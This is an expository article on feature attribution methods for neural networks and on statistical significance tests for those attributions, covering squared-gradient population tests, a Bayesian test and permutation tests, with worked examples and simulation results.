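# Testing whether a neural network's feature attributions are statistically significant, globally and for individual instances

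## What attributions and significance tests compute

A neural network is a function with many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of recorded examples. It can predict house prices or tumour responses well without a readable explanation of why it returned a particular number. Feature attribution methods partly explain a single prediction by giving each input feature a positive or negative score, called an attribution, meant to express how much that feature contributed.

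Attribution methods give most features a nonzero score, whether or not they matter much, and people act on the scores. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, describe an oncologist who receives a recommended treatment and a list of genes that explain it. Gene expression is highly correlated, so the list may contain many false positives, and the oncologist may believe that the model found cancer-driving genes that it actually ignores. Significance tests are a standard statistical tool for separating effects from noise, but they are awkward to apply to attributions because "noise" can mean several things and a claim that a feature matters can be about the world, the trained network or the explanation itself.

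### Five ways to score a feature

The input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the trained network is $f$, and the score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. The very small network $f(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ is enough to compare the methods, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$ is the rectified linear unit. At $a = b = 1$ the output is 1.

The simplest score is the gradient, $\phi_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Near $(1, 1)$ the quantity $2a - b$ is positive, so the gradient is $(2, -1)$. Both scores are zero where $2a - b$ is negative.

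Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the prediction $f(x)$ as a quantity of "relevance", which they share out among the neurons of each earlier layer while trying to hold the total fixed. Neuron $i$ sends neuron $j$ the amount $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, its activation times the connecting weight. If $z_j$ is the sum of everything neuron $j$ receives, including a constant bias term, then neuron $i$ gets back

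$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j ,$$

and its own relevance is the sum of these amounts over all $j$. The ratio explodes when $z_j$ is close to zero, so Bach and colleagues also offer a version with a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, which absorbs a little of the relevance, as the bias does. In the example the two inputs send 2 and $-1$, the sum is 1, and the scores are $(2, -1)$.

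Another rule from Bach and colleagues separates positive contributions from negative ones and weights the two groups by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ gives $(2, -1)$ again, but $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives $(1, 0)$. Both results count as LRP because Bach and colleagues define it by a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm.

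DeepLIFT works with differences. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare the input $x$ with a reference input, or baseline, $x'$, which the user picks to stand for a neutral case. For handwritten digits they use all zeros, the background of the images. For DNA they use the expected frequencies of the four letters, or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. The scores must add up to the change in output:

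$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In a linear unit, feature $i$ contributes its weight times its difference from the baseline, $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$. At a nonlinearity such as ReLU, the "Rescale" rule multiplies each contribution by a finite slope, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

With the baseline $(0, 0)$, both $2a - b$ and the output rise from 0 to 1, so the finite slope is 1 and the scores are $(2, -1)$. With the baseline $(0, 1)$, $2a - b$ rises from $-1$ to 1 while the output rises only from 0 to 1, so the slope is one half. The score for $a$ is then $2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, and the score for $b$ is 0 because $b$ equals its baseline value.

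An input can also have a zero gradient and a DeepLIFT score well above zero. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient for each is zero, and resetting either one alone to 0 doesn't change the output. DeepLIFT with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives each input a score of one half.

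The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it the widely used attribution framework SHAP. Let $v(S)$ stand for the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

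The formula gives the average change in output when feature $i$ is revealed, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order. In the example, unrevealed features are set to their baseline value of 0. Revealing $a$ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and revealing $b$ then lowers it to 1. Revealing $b$ first leaves the output at 0, and revealing $a$ then raises it to 1. The average changes are $1.5$ for $a$ and $-0.5$ for $b$.

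A network needs a value for every input, so the attributions depend on how the unknown features are filled in. Their values can come from a fixed baseline, from a reference distribution that ignores the known features, or from the distribution conditional on the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the last two methods give the same $v$ only when the features are independent. Computing Shapley values exactly requires $2^d$ values of $v$, so with more than about twenty features software usually has to sample, and sampled Shapley values vary from run to run.

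LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the network in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate perturbed copies $z$ of the input, run the network on each, and choose a linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

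Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input are kept in $z$, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The attributions are the slopes of $g$.

How those slopes change as the neighbourhood shrinks depends on how the copies are made. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds Gaussian noise to continuous features. Its slopes equal, in expectation, those of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) covers both methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that SmoothGrad tends to the plain gradient as the noise goes to zero, so C-LIME's expected slopes do too. In the example, noise with standard deviation 1 gives slopes of about $(1.35,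 -0.67)$, because the noise often pushes $2a - b$ below zero, where the network is flat. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the slopes are $(2, -1)$ to four decimal places.

The original LIME switches parts of the input on and off, and its slopes have a different limit. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives that, with the default kernel and no penalty term, the slopes approach leave-one-out differences. The difference for feature $i$ is $f(x)$ minus the output with only that feature removed. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the differences are $(1, -1)$.

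In either case, LIME estimates slopes from a finite number of random copies, so a very narrow neighbourhood makes the estimates less reliable. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that narrower kernels fit the network more closely but make the coefficients less stable. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the width also changes the size of the coefficients, and some widths can drive an important feature's coefficient to zero.

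| Method | Setting | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 2 | −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | none | 2 | −1 |
| LRP, split rule | α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | baseline (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT | baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value | baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| C-LIME | width tends to 0 | 2 | −1 |
| LIME with on/off features | baseline (0, 0), width tends to 0 | 1 | −1 |

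The score of $b$ in this table is $-1$, $-0.5$ or 0, depending on the method and its settings. Noise doesn't cause these differences, because the function is known exactly and the input is the same in every row. "The attribution of $b$ is zero" can therefore mean different hypotheses, depending on the score and baseline, and a test result means little until the analyst names both. Attribution methods also disagree on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

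### How a significance test works

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that the analyst tries to reject. For attributions, the null hypothesis is usually that a feature has no effect, under a specified definition of "effect". The analyst then computes a test statistic, a single number such as an attribution or an average of attributions, and works out how that number would vary if the null hypothesis were true.

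The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the squared gradient for a feature averages 0.03. If a feature with no effect would reach an average of 0.03 or more in 2% of samples, the p-value is 0.02. This does not mean the feature has a 2% chance of being irrelevant, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the feature has no effect.

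A test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, often 0.05. The Type I error rate is how often the test rejects a null hypothesis that is true, and a valid test keeps this rate at or below $\alpha$. Power is how often the test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces Type I errors but also reduces power. A test with little power often misses real effects, so a large p-value from such a test is weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

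A small p-value does not show that an effect is large. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how far SHAP and LIME scores shift when numerical features are cut into bins. With 120 paired instances, nearly every planned comparison was significant, most with p-values below 0.001. Yet the top of the feature ranking never changed. With five or more bins, the shift in LIME's scores was no larger than the difference between two LIME runs on identical input, so a user who ran LIME once with binning and once without could not have distinguished the shift from noise.

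Networks have many features, and testing more irrelevant ones makes a false positive more likely. If five features are irrelevant and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is $1 - 0.95^5$, about 23%. With a hundred irrelevant features, the analyst should expect five false positives. One remedy is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the features reported as significant.

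The usual way to do this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and report the features at ranks 1 to $k$. Take a model of house prices with five features and $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Threshold $k\alpha/5$ | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor area | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
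| 2 | Distance to a station | 0.022 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | Age of the house | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | Garden size | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | Colour of the door | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

Distance to a station misses its own threshold but still counts as significant, because the age of the house, one rank below it, meets the threshold for its own rank. Without any correction, garden size would also have passed. The older Bonferroni correction, which guards against even a single false alarm by comparing every p-value with $\alpha/5 = 0.01$, would have kept only floor area.

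Burns and colleagues note that Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the FDR when the tests are independent or have any of a large class of positive dependencies. For arbitrary dependence, they point to the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which in this example divides every threshold by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 \approx 2.28$ and again leaves only floor area. Input features are often correlated in complicated ways, so the choice between the two procedures can matter a lot. Both procedures limit the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated analyses, not the proportion in any particular list.

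### The function in the world and the function in the computer

A null hypothesis has to be about some function, and there are two candidates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, write the outcome as

$$y = f_0(X) + \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{E}[\epsilon \mid X] = 0.$$

The data-generating function $f_0$, which nobody observes, gives the average outcome in the population for each combination of features. The trained network $f$ estimates $f_0$ from a finite sample, and the two functions can have different attributions.

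Suppose that house prices depend only on floor area, and that the number of rooms tracks floor area almost perfectly in the training data. The slope of $f_0$ with respect to rooms is then zero. But training may well produce a network $f$ that divides the weight between rooms and floor area, since it would predict about as well as one that uses floor area alone. The number of rooms then affects the output of $f$ but not of $f_0$. Someone auditing a deployed pricing model should care about $f$, while an economist using the network to learn about the housing market should care about $f_0$ and could be misled by even a perfectly accurate explanation of $f$.

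The usual null hypothesis, that a feature has exactly no effect, suits $f_0$ much better than $f$. Burns and colleagues explain that a dense network's output is a deterministic function of all its inputs, so changing any input changes the output at least in some distant decimal place, and a null hypothesis of no dependence is always false. A test about $f$ therefore needs a different null hypothesis. Burns and colleagues use one that says, roughly, that the observed prediction would be unsurprising if an uninformative draw had replaced the feature.

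Claims about $f_0$ also come in three scopes. The global version is due to Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, who measure the influence of feature $j$ by

$$\lambda_j = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \bigl(\partial_j f_0(x)\bigr)^2 \, \mu(dx),$$

where $\partial_j f_0$ is the slope of $f_0$ with respect to feature $j$, and test the null hypothesis $\lambda_j = 0$. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The measure $\mu$ sets how much each region of the input space $\mathcal{X}$ counts, and a natural choice is the distribution of the features themselves, which makes $\lambda_j$ the average squared slope in the population. If $f_0$ is linear, $\lambda_j$ is proportional to the squared coefficient, and the null hypothesis is the one behind the ordinary t-test of a regression coefficient. Global significance is evidence against $\lambda_j = 0$.

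For local significance, Liu and colleagues take the same integral over a chosen sub-population $U$, a part of $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\eta_j(U) = \int_U \bigl(\partial_j f_0(x)\bigr)^2 \, \mu(dx).$$

For instance-wise significance they shrink the sub-population to a single input $x$ and use the slope there, $\partial_j f_0(x)$, without squaring it.

Their example is $f_0(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ with $x_0$ standard normal. The slope is 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones, and each half of the line has probability $\tfrac12$, so the global measure is $\tfrac12$. The instance-wise measure at $x_0 = -0.3$ is 0, which shows that a feature can matter globally but not for a particular input. The local measure is 0 on the negative half and $\tfrac12$ on the positive half. It is $\tfrac12$ rather than 1 on the positive half because the local integral is not divided by the size of the sub-population.

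Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods did not focus on local and instance-wise testing. That is fair, though Horel and Giesecke's measure $\mu$ can already put uniform weight on a subset, which amounts to a local test. Testing single inputs is the larger step, and it brings the option of replacing the gradient with LRP, DeepLIFT or LIME scores. That option complicates the claim about $f_0$, because LRP's rules refer to the layers of a network and $f_0$ has no layers.

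### What can be random

A p-value is a probability, so something has to vary. In this field there are five candidates:

- The training data. Another sample from the same population would have produced another network and other attributions.
- The training run. Different starting weights, or a different order of examples, can lead to a different network from the same data.
- The replacement draws. To imitate the absence of a feature, an analyst can redraw its value from some distribution, and the prediction changes with each draw.
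- The attribution algorithm's own sampling. LIME and most Shapley software use random perturbations, and a second run on the same input gives somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) is an early study of this kind of uncertainty in LIME.
- Noise in the input. A second scan of the same patient would not match the first pixel for pixel, and the region that an attribution map highlights could move.

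These choices lead to four views of significance. Horel and Giesecke treat the training sample as random and derive how the squared-gradient statistic would vary from sample to sample. Their network grows with the data and can approximate any continuous function, so the inference in large samples concerns $f_0$. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) also targets $f_0$ and starts from partial derivatives, but it estimates the null distribution by resampling the data, on the grounds that a formula is hard to derive.

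Liu and colleagues treat the data as fixed and the network's weights as random. Their Bayesian test, nFBST, uses the data to update a prior distribution over the weights, then examines how an attribution varies across the networks that remain plausible. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 that measures evidence for the null hypothesis but is not a p-value.

Burns and colleagues fix the network and the input and vary only the randomly drawn replacements. Their conclusions concern $f$ at that one input, relative to the distribution the replacements are drawn from.

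In the remaining view, the tests are about the explanation. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) treats the sampling inside SHAP and LIME as the random element and tests whether a ranking of features would stay the same if the algorithm ran again. Tests that allow for noise in the input also belong to this group.

| View | What varies | What stays fixed | What the verdict concerns |
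|---|---|---|---|
| Population tests on gradients | training data | the population | $f_0$ |
| Bayesian test (nFBST) | weights, given the data | training data | $f_0$, through plausible networks |
| Replacement tests | replacement draws | $f$ and the input | $f$ at one input |
| Tests of the explanation's noise | the algorithm's sampling, or noise in the input | $f$ | the ranking or the highlighted region |

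The table has no separate row for the training run. Horel and Giesecke, for instance, assume that the fitted network is close to the best fit available in its class, so the starting weights play no role in their analysis. In practice, two analysts with the same data but different random seeds may end up with different networks.

More computing time can make the sampling error of a Shapley estimate as small as desired, which gives a precise attribution for $f$, but it does not reduce the difference between $f$ and $f_0$. A feature can therefore rank first in every run of SHAP and still have no effect in the population.

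## Testing a feature over a population with squared gradients

When the question is about $f_0$, the trained network is only an estimate, like a fitted regression line. A t-test on a regression coefficient tests whether its population value is zero. There is no need to test whether the fitted value is zero, because it almost never is. Horel and Giesecke apply this reasoning to neural networks. In their test, a feature is significant if the network's slopes in that feature are larger than sampling error would produce if $f_0$ were flat in it.

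### Why tests on the weights failed

Early tests examined a network's weights, the obvious counterpart of regression coefficients. In 1989 Halbert White worked out how a trained network's weights vary in large samples, which lets an analyst test whether the weights leaving an input are all zero. Olden and Jackson (2002) combined a randomization test with Garson's 1991 importance score, which is calculated from the sizes of the weights.

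Many different weight settings give the same function. For example, we can add two hidden units to a trained network with one hidden layer, and give them identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, say 5 and −5. The two units cancel for every input, so the function doesn't change. Their incoming weights can be anything, so a feature with no effect can have very large weights and a high Garson score.

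This redundancy also undermines the usual standard errors, which require the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the weights. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that the matrix has no inverse for a wide range of network weights. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) recommends a joint test of all the weights leaving an input. This is defensible for a small network without redundant units, which can avoid the problem, but hard to justify for a large one.

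Some early tests assessed an input as a whole rather than single weights. In *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, White and Racine (2001) used resampling to test whether inputs are irrelevant and reported reasonable error rates and power in a small simulation. Likelihood ratio tests compare the full network with one trained without the feature. Horel and Giesecke object that resampling takes a lot of computation for networks and that likelihood ratio tests require repeated retraining. Their own test needs one trained network and uses the slope of the network's function, which is the same for every equivalent setting of the weights.

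### The null distribution

The null hypothesis is $\lambda_j = 0$, where $\lambda_j$ is the mean squared slope of $f_0$ with respect to feature $j$. If $f_n$ is the network trained on $n$ observations, the test statistic is

$$\hat\lambda_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( \partial_j f_n(X_i) \bigr)^2 .$$

Standard software computes these derivatives with little computation. The statistic $\hat\lambda_j$ is almost never exactly zero, because the network fits some of the noise in its training data. To test a feature, we therefore need to know how large $\hat\lambda_j$ tends to be when $\lambda_j$ is zero.

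The test depends on how far the fitted network $f_n$ is from the true regression function $f_0$. Horel and Giesecke treat the network as a sieve estimator, so the class of functions it can represent grows with the sample. A network with a fixed number of hidden units cannot match most functions exactly, however much data it has. The number of hidden units $K_n$ must satisfy $K_n^{2+1/d} \log K_n = O(n)$, where $d$ is the number of features. This condition limits only how fast $K_n$ grows and doesn't determine how many units to use on a particular data set.

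Under their conditions, the error of the network shrinks in proportion to $1/r_n$, with

$$r_n = \left( \frac{n}{\log n} \right)^{\frac{d+1}{2(2d+1)}}, \qquad r_n (f_n - f_0) \Rightarrow h^* .$$

The arrow means that the distribution of the left-hand side approaches that of the random function $h^*$. A Gaussian process assigns a random height to every function in the class, with correlated heights for similar functions, and $h^*$ is the function with the greatest height.

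With 8 features and 100,000 observations, the exponent is $9/34$, so $r_n$ is about 11 and $r_n^2$ about 122. The corresponding number for a linear regression coefficient is $\sqrt{n}$, about 316. Halving the network's error from this starting point takes about 17 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a regression coefficient.

The next step is to get from the error in $f_n$ to the error in the squared slope. Statisticians normally use the delta method, which multiplies the error in an estimate by the rate at which the quantity of interest changes with it. Here that rate is zero. Under the null hypothesis $\partial_j f_0 = 0$, so an error of $h / r_n$ in the function gives

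$$\int \left( \partial_j f_0 + \frac{\partial_j h}{r_n} \right)^2 d\mu = \frac{1}{r_n^2} \int (\partial_j h)^2 \, d\mu .$$

There is no term in $1/r_n$, and a first-order calculation would imply that the statistic doesn't vary at all. Horel and Giesecke therefore use a second-order delta method and multiply by $r_n^2$:

$$r_n^2 \, \hat\lambda_j \Rightarrow \int (\partial_j h^*)^2 \, d\mu .$$

The same thing happens with a single number. If the true value is zero and its estimate has a normal error, the square of the estimate has a chi-square distribution and shrinks twice as fast as the estimate on a logarithmic scale.

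To make the limit explicit, they write functions as sums of basis functions, such as sines and cosines. The limiting distribution becomes

$$\frac{B^2}{\sum_i \chi_i^2 / d_i^2} \; \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij}^2}{d_i^4} \, \chi_i^2 ,$$

where the $\chi_i^2$ are independent chi-square variables, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the factor that appears when basis function $i$ is differentiated with respect to feature $j$, and $d_i$ is a weight that is larger for functions that oscillate faster. They call this a mixture of chi-square distributions, although strictly it is a ratio of two weighted sums.

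The constant $B$ limits how rough $f_0$ can be by bounding the combined size of the function and its derivatives up to order $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 2$, which is 6 for 8 features. A bound of this kind is necessary because two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes if one of them oscillates rapidly.

Oddly, the critical value in this formula grows with $B^2$, but the variance of the noise in the outcome cancels out. In a t-test, noisier data make it harder for a given coefficient to reach significance. Here noise can matter only through the way an analyst estimates $B$.

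I think the cause is one of the theorem's assumptions.

 

Least squares picks the function with the best average fit, which combines random fluctuation with a penalty equal to the mean squared distance from $f_0$. The theorem assumes that the trained network nearly maximises the fluctuation alone. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and the omitted penalty pulls the estimate towards $f_0$. Without the penalty, $h^*$ always lies at the edge of the permitted class, so $B$ determines its size.

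### Two ways to compute a critical value

In the series method, Horel and Giesecke use the formula directly. They cut off its infinite sums, draw the chi-square variables 10,000 times, and take the 95th percentile of the results as the critical value for a test at the 5% level. The method needs a basis that suits the distribution of the features, and their worked case assumes independent features distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The method also becomes unmanageable as features are added, because cutting off the sums at order 4 leaves $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations of frequencies for 8 features and $4^{68}$ for 68.

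The series method also needs a value for $B$. If $B$ is too small, $f_0$ falls outside the permitted class, and if $B$ is too large, the test loses power. To estimate $B$, Horel and Giesecke add several columns of pure noise to the data and train the network on the expanded data. They then divide the largest statistic among the noise columns by the average of the simulated limit with $B = 1$. Using the largest statistic rather than the mean makes the estimate more likely to be large enough.

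The discretization method replaces the infinite class of functions with a finite collection:

1. Generate 500 networks with random weights and the same architecture as the trained one.
2. Draw a random height for each network from a normal distribution whose variance is the network's mean squared output.
3. Pick the network with the greatest height as a stand-in for $h^*$, and compute its mean squared slope for the feature being tested.
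4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile.

In the theory the heights of similar functions are correlated, but the simulation sets these correlations to zero. It also replaces $B$ with the spread of the random weights, which Horel and Giesecke set by a standard rule for initialising networks. Larger random weights would give steeper functions and a higher critical value, so the method still depends on an arbitrary scale.

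### Eight simulated features

The simulation uses eight independent features, uniform between −1 and 1, and the function

$$f_0(X) = e^{X_5 X_6} + X_2 X_3 + X_1^2 + \cos X_4 + 0.1 X_7 + 8 ,$$

which Liu and colleagues later reused for nFBST. The outcome is this function plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and $X_8$ has no effect. Horel and Giesecke trained a network with 25 sigmoid hidden units on 100,000 observations. Because the function is known, the exact values of $\lambda_j$ are easy to work out and compare with the network's estimates:

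| Feature | Exact $\lambda_j$ | Estimate $\hat\lambda_j$ | Increase in loss without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.333 | 1.31 | 0.0894 |
| $X_2$ | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.112 |
| $X_3$ | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.112 |
| $X_4$ | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.0209 |
| $X_5$ | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0.130 |
| $X_6$ | 0.487 | 0.479 | 0.130 |
| $X_7$ | 0.010 | 0.0101 | 0.0035 |
| $X_8$ | 0 | 0.0000042 | 0.0000035 |

The estimates are very good. The last column shows the increase in loss when the network is retrained without each feature, and it ranks the features differently, with $X_1$ first by squared slope but fifth by loss. The squared slope measures how steeply the outcome responds to a feature, while the increase in loss measures how much of the outcome's variation the other features cannot explain. Horel and Giesecke knew of no significance test for the increase in loss. According to *Variable Importance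 Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026), most of the available test statistics are now differences of this kind.

Horel and Giesecke repeated the test on 250 simulated data sets to measure error rates. The table shows the share of data sets in which each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

| Feature | Series | Discretization | Discretization, correlated features | t-test in a linear model |
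|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ to $X_6$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| $X_7$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_8$ (no effect) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The t-test finds only $X_7$ significant, the one feature with a linear effect. The other six have curved or interacting effects whose best straight-line slope is zero, so a linear model misses them even with 100,000 observations. This is a good reason to use a flexible model.

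The gradient test detects all seven relevant features every time, but the task is easy. Even the weakest effect, $0.1 X_7$, has a standard deviation almost six times that of the noise. The statistic for $X_7$ is about 2,400 times the one for $X_8$, so a wide range of critical values would separate the two. The simulation therefore gives little idea of the test's power against weak effects.

The results for $X_8$ are less reassuring, because the series method's Type I error rate is seven times its nominal value. Horel and Giesecke suggest that the approximate limiting distribution understates how much the statistic varies in finite samples. The discretization test made no rejections in 250 trials, a result they describe as perfect. But a test with a true 5% level would reject about 12 times in 250, and the chance of it never rejecting would be about 3 in a million. The discretization test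 avoids false rejections here because its critical value is too high. The two approximations of the same limit therefore err in opposite directions, even with a larger sample than most applied researchers have.

The results barely change in the correlated version, where the correlations are about 0.1 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0.3 between $X_4$ and $X_7$, and 0.5 between $X_5$ and $X_6$. However, $X_8$ remains independent of everything else, so the experiment does not test the hardest case, an irrelevant feature that is strongly correlated with a relevant one.

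### House sales in Merced County

Horel and Giesecke then applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. The outcome is the logarithm of the sale price, and the 68 features describe the house, its mortgage and taxes, and economic conditions. They used 70% of the sales for training, chose a network with 150 hidden units, and computed critical values by discretization.

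At the 5% level, 64 of the 68 features were significant. The previous sale price had the largest statistic (1.640), followed by the area of the land (1.615) and the month of sale (1.340). The floor area of the house ranked tenth, at 0.057. The other four features all measure typical price changes for homes sold after foreclosure, and their statistics were below 0.00005.

With so many sales, the test rules out only 4 of the 68 features, and the sizes of the test statistics are more informative than whether each feature is significant. Horel and Giesecke recommend ranking features by these statistics once significance is established. They report no p-values for individual features and no correction for testing 68 of them.

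A more basic difficulty is that some features overlap, since the data include the assessed values of the land and the buildings as well as their total. The slope with respect to the total describes what happens when the total changes and both parts stay fixed, which is impossible. No amount of data can determine that slope, but the network still produces one, and the total assessed value ranks sixth. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the features to have a positive density everywhere in a $d$-dimensional box. The house data violate that condition, so the test's guarantee doesn't cover them.

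Overlap may also explain why floor area ranks low. Taxes and the previous sale price already reflect the size of a house, and the test measures only what floor area adds when those are held constant.

### Deeper networks, noisier data and single inputs

The theory covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, because the proof depends on a bound on the complexity of the function class and the bounds available for deeper networks were too loose. *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks* (Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin, 2020) extended the test to several layers of smooth units with bounded weights. *Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests* (Fallahgoul, 2025) removed the bound on the weights and allowed ReLU units, but includes no simulations of the test's error rates.

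The simulations by Fallahgoul and colleagues are harder than the original ones and include the case missing from them. They imitate stock returns, which are mostly noise, and the networks explain only about 4% of the variation in new data. Three features matter, three others have no effect but are correlated with those that do, and the rest are irrelevant. With the standard discretization and about 12,000 training observations, the test at the 5% level detected the real effects in 69% to 82% of runs, but it also rejected the null hypothesis for the correlated but irrelevant features in 12% to 21%. For the remaining features, the median p-value rounded to 1, whereas a well-calibrated test would give about 0.5.

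So the test gave too many false positives for features that resemble a relevant one, and almost none for the others. The simulation's design may partly explain this, since its noise depends on some of the features and the theory assumes that it doesn't. But the noise in real financial data is likely to depend on features too.

Their study of actual US stock returns also raises doubts about calibration. It reports p-values for 78 company characteristics in each of five networks, and none is above 0.12. The p-values of irrelevant features should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so either nearly all 78 characteristics have some effect or the critical values are wrong. The theory does not show which is true, because the factor that multiplies the statistic contains an unknown constant. Fallahgoul and colleagues used factors ranging from 106 to 206 across the five networks.

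*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another large-sample test. It estimates a matrix with a set of coefficients for each feature and tests whether a given feature's coefficients are all zero, using a statistic that follows a normal distribution at the usual $\sqrt{n}$ rate. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* uses resampling instead, so it needs no limiting distribution.

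None of these population tests shows whether a feature is significant for a single input. In the simulation, $X_1$ is clearly significant over the population, with a mean squared slope of 1.31. But the slope of $X_1^2$ is $2X_1$, which is close to 2 for an observation near the upper edge of the range and zero for an observation in the middle, a difference the test result doesn't reflect.

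## Permutation tests and false discovery control for many features

Horel and Giesecke derive a limiting distribution with an unknown constant, and in their simulation both ways of approximating it missed the nominal error rate. A permutation test avoids the derivation. The analyst shuffles the data to make the null hypothesis true, retrains the network on many shuffled copies, and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as on the original data. As before, the claim concerns $f_0$ and the randomness comes from the training data.

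In *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, Francesca Mandel and Ian Barnett built two permutation tests, one for whether a feature has any effect and one for whether the effect is linear. They avoided a formula because much of the existing theory assumes that training reaches the best possible network, which is hard to verify. Random training methods also add variation that a formula would have to include.

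### Shuffling one feature

The null hypothesis of the association test is that feature $j$ has no association with the outcome, which Mandel and Barnett express as a slope of zero at every observation. The test runs on the training data:

1. Train a network and compute the mean squared slope $T$ for feature $j$, the same statistic that Horel and Giesecke use.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ among the observations, leaving the outcome and all other features in place.
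3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and compute its mean squared slope $T^{(b)}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled statistics that are at least as large as $T$.

Mandel and Barnett simulated 500 data sets per setting, each with 500 observations and four independent features, and tested one of the features using 500 permutations. They compared the test with linear regression and with a generalized additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per feature. The table shows how often each method rejected the null hypothesis when the tested feature's own coefficient was zero. The nominal rate was 5%, with a stricter threshold of 0.035 for the additive model.

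| Form of the relationship | Network, one hidden layer | Network, two hidden layers | Linear regression | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Smooth curves | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Truncated products | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

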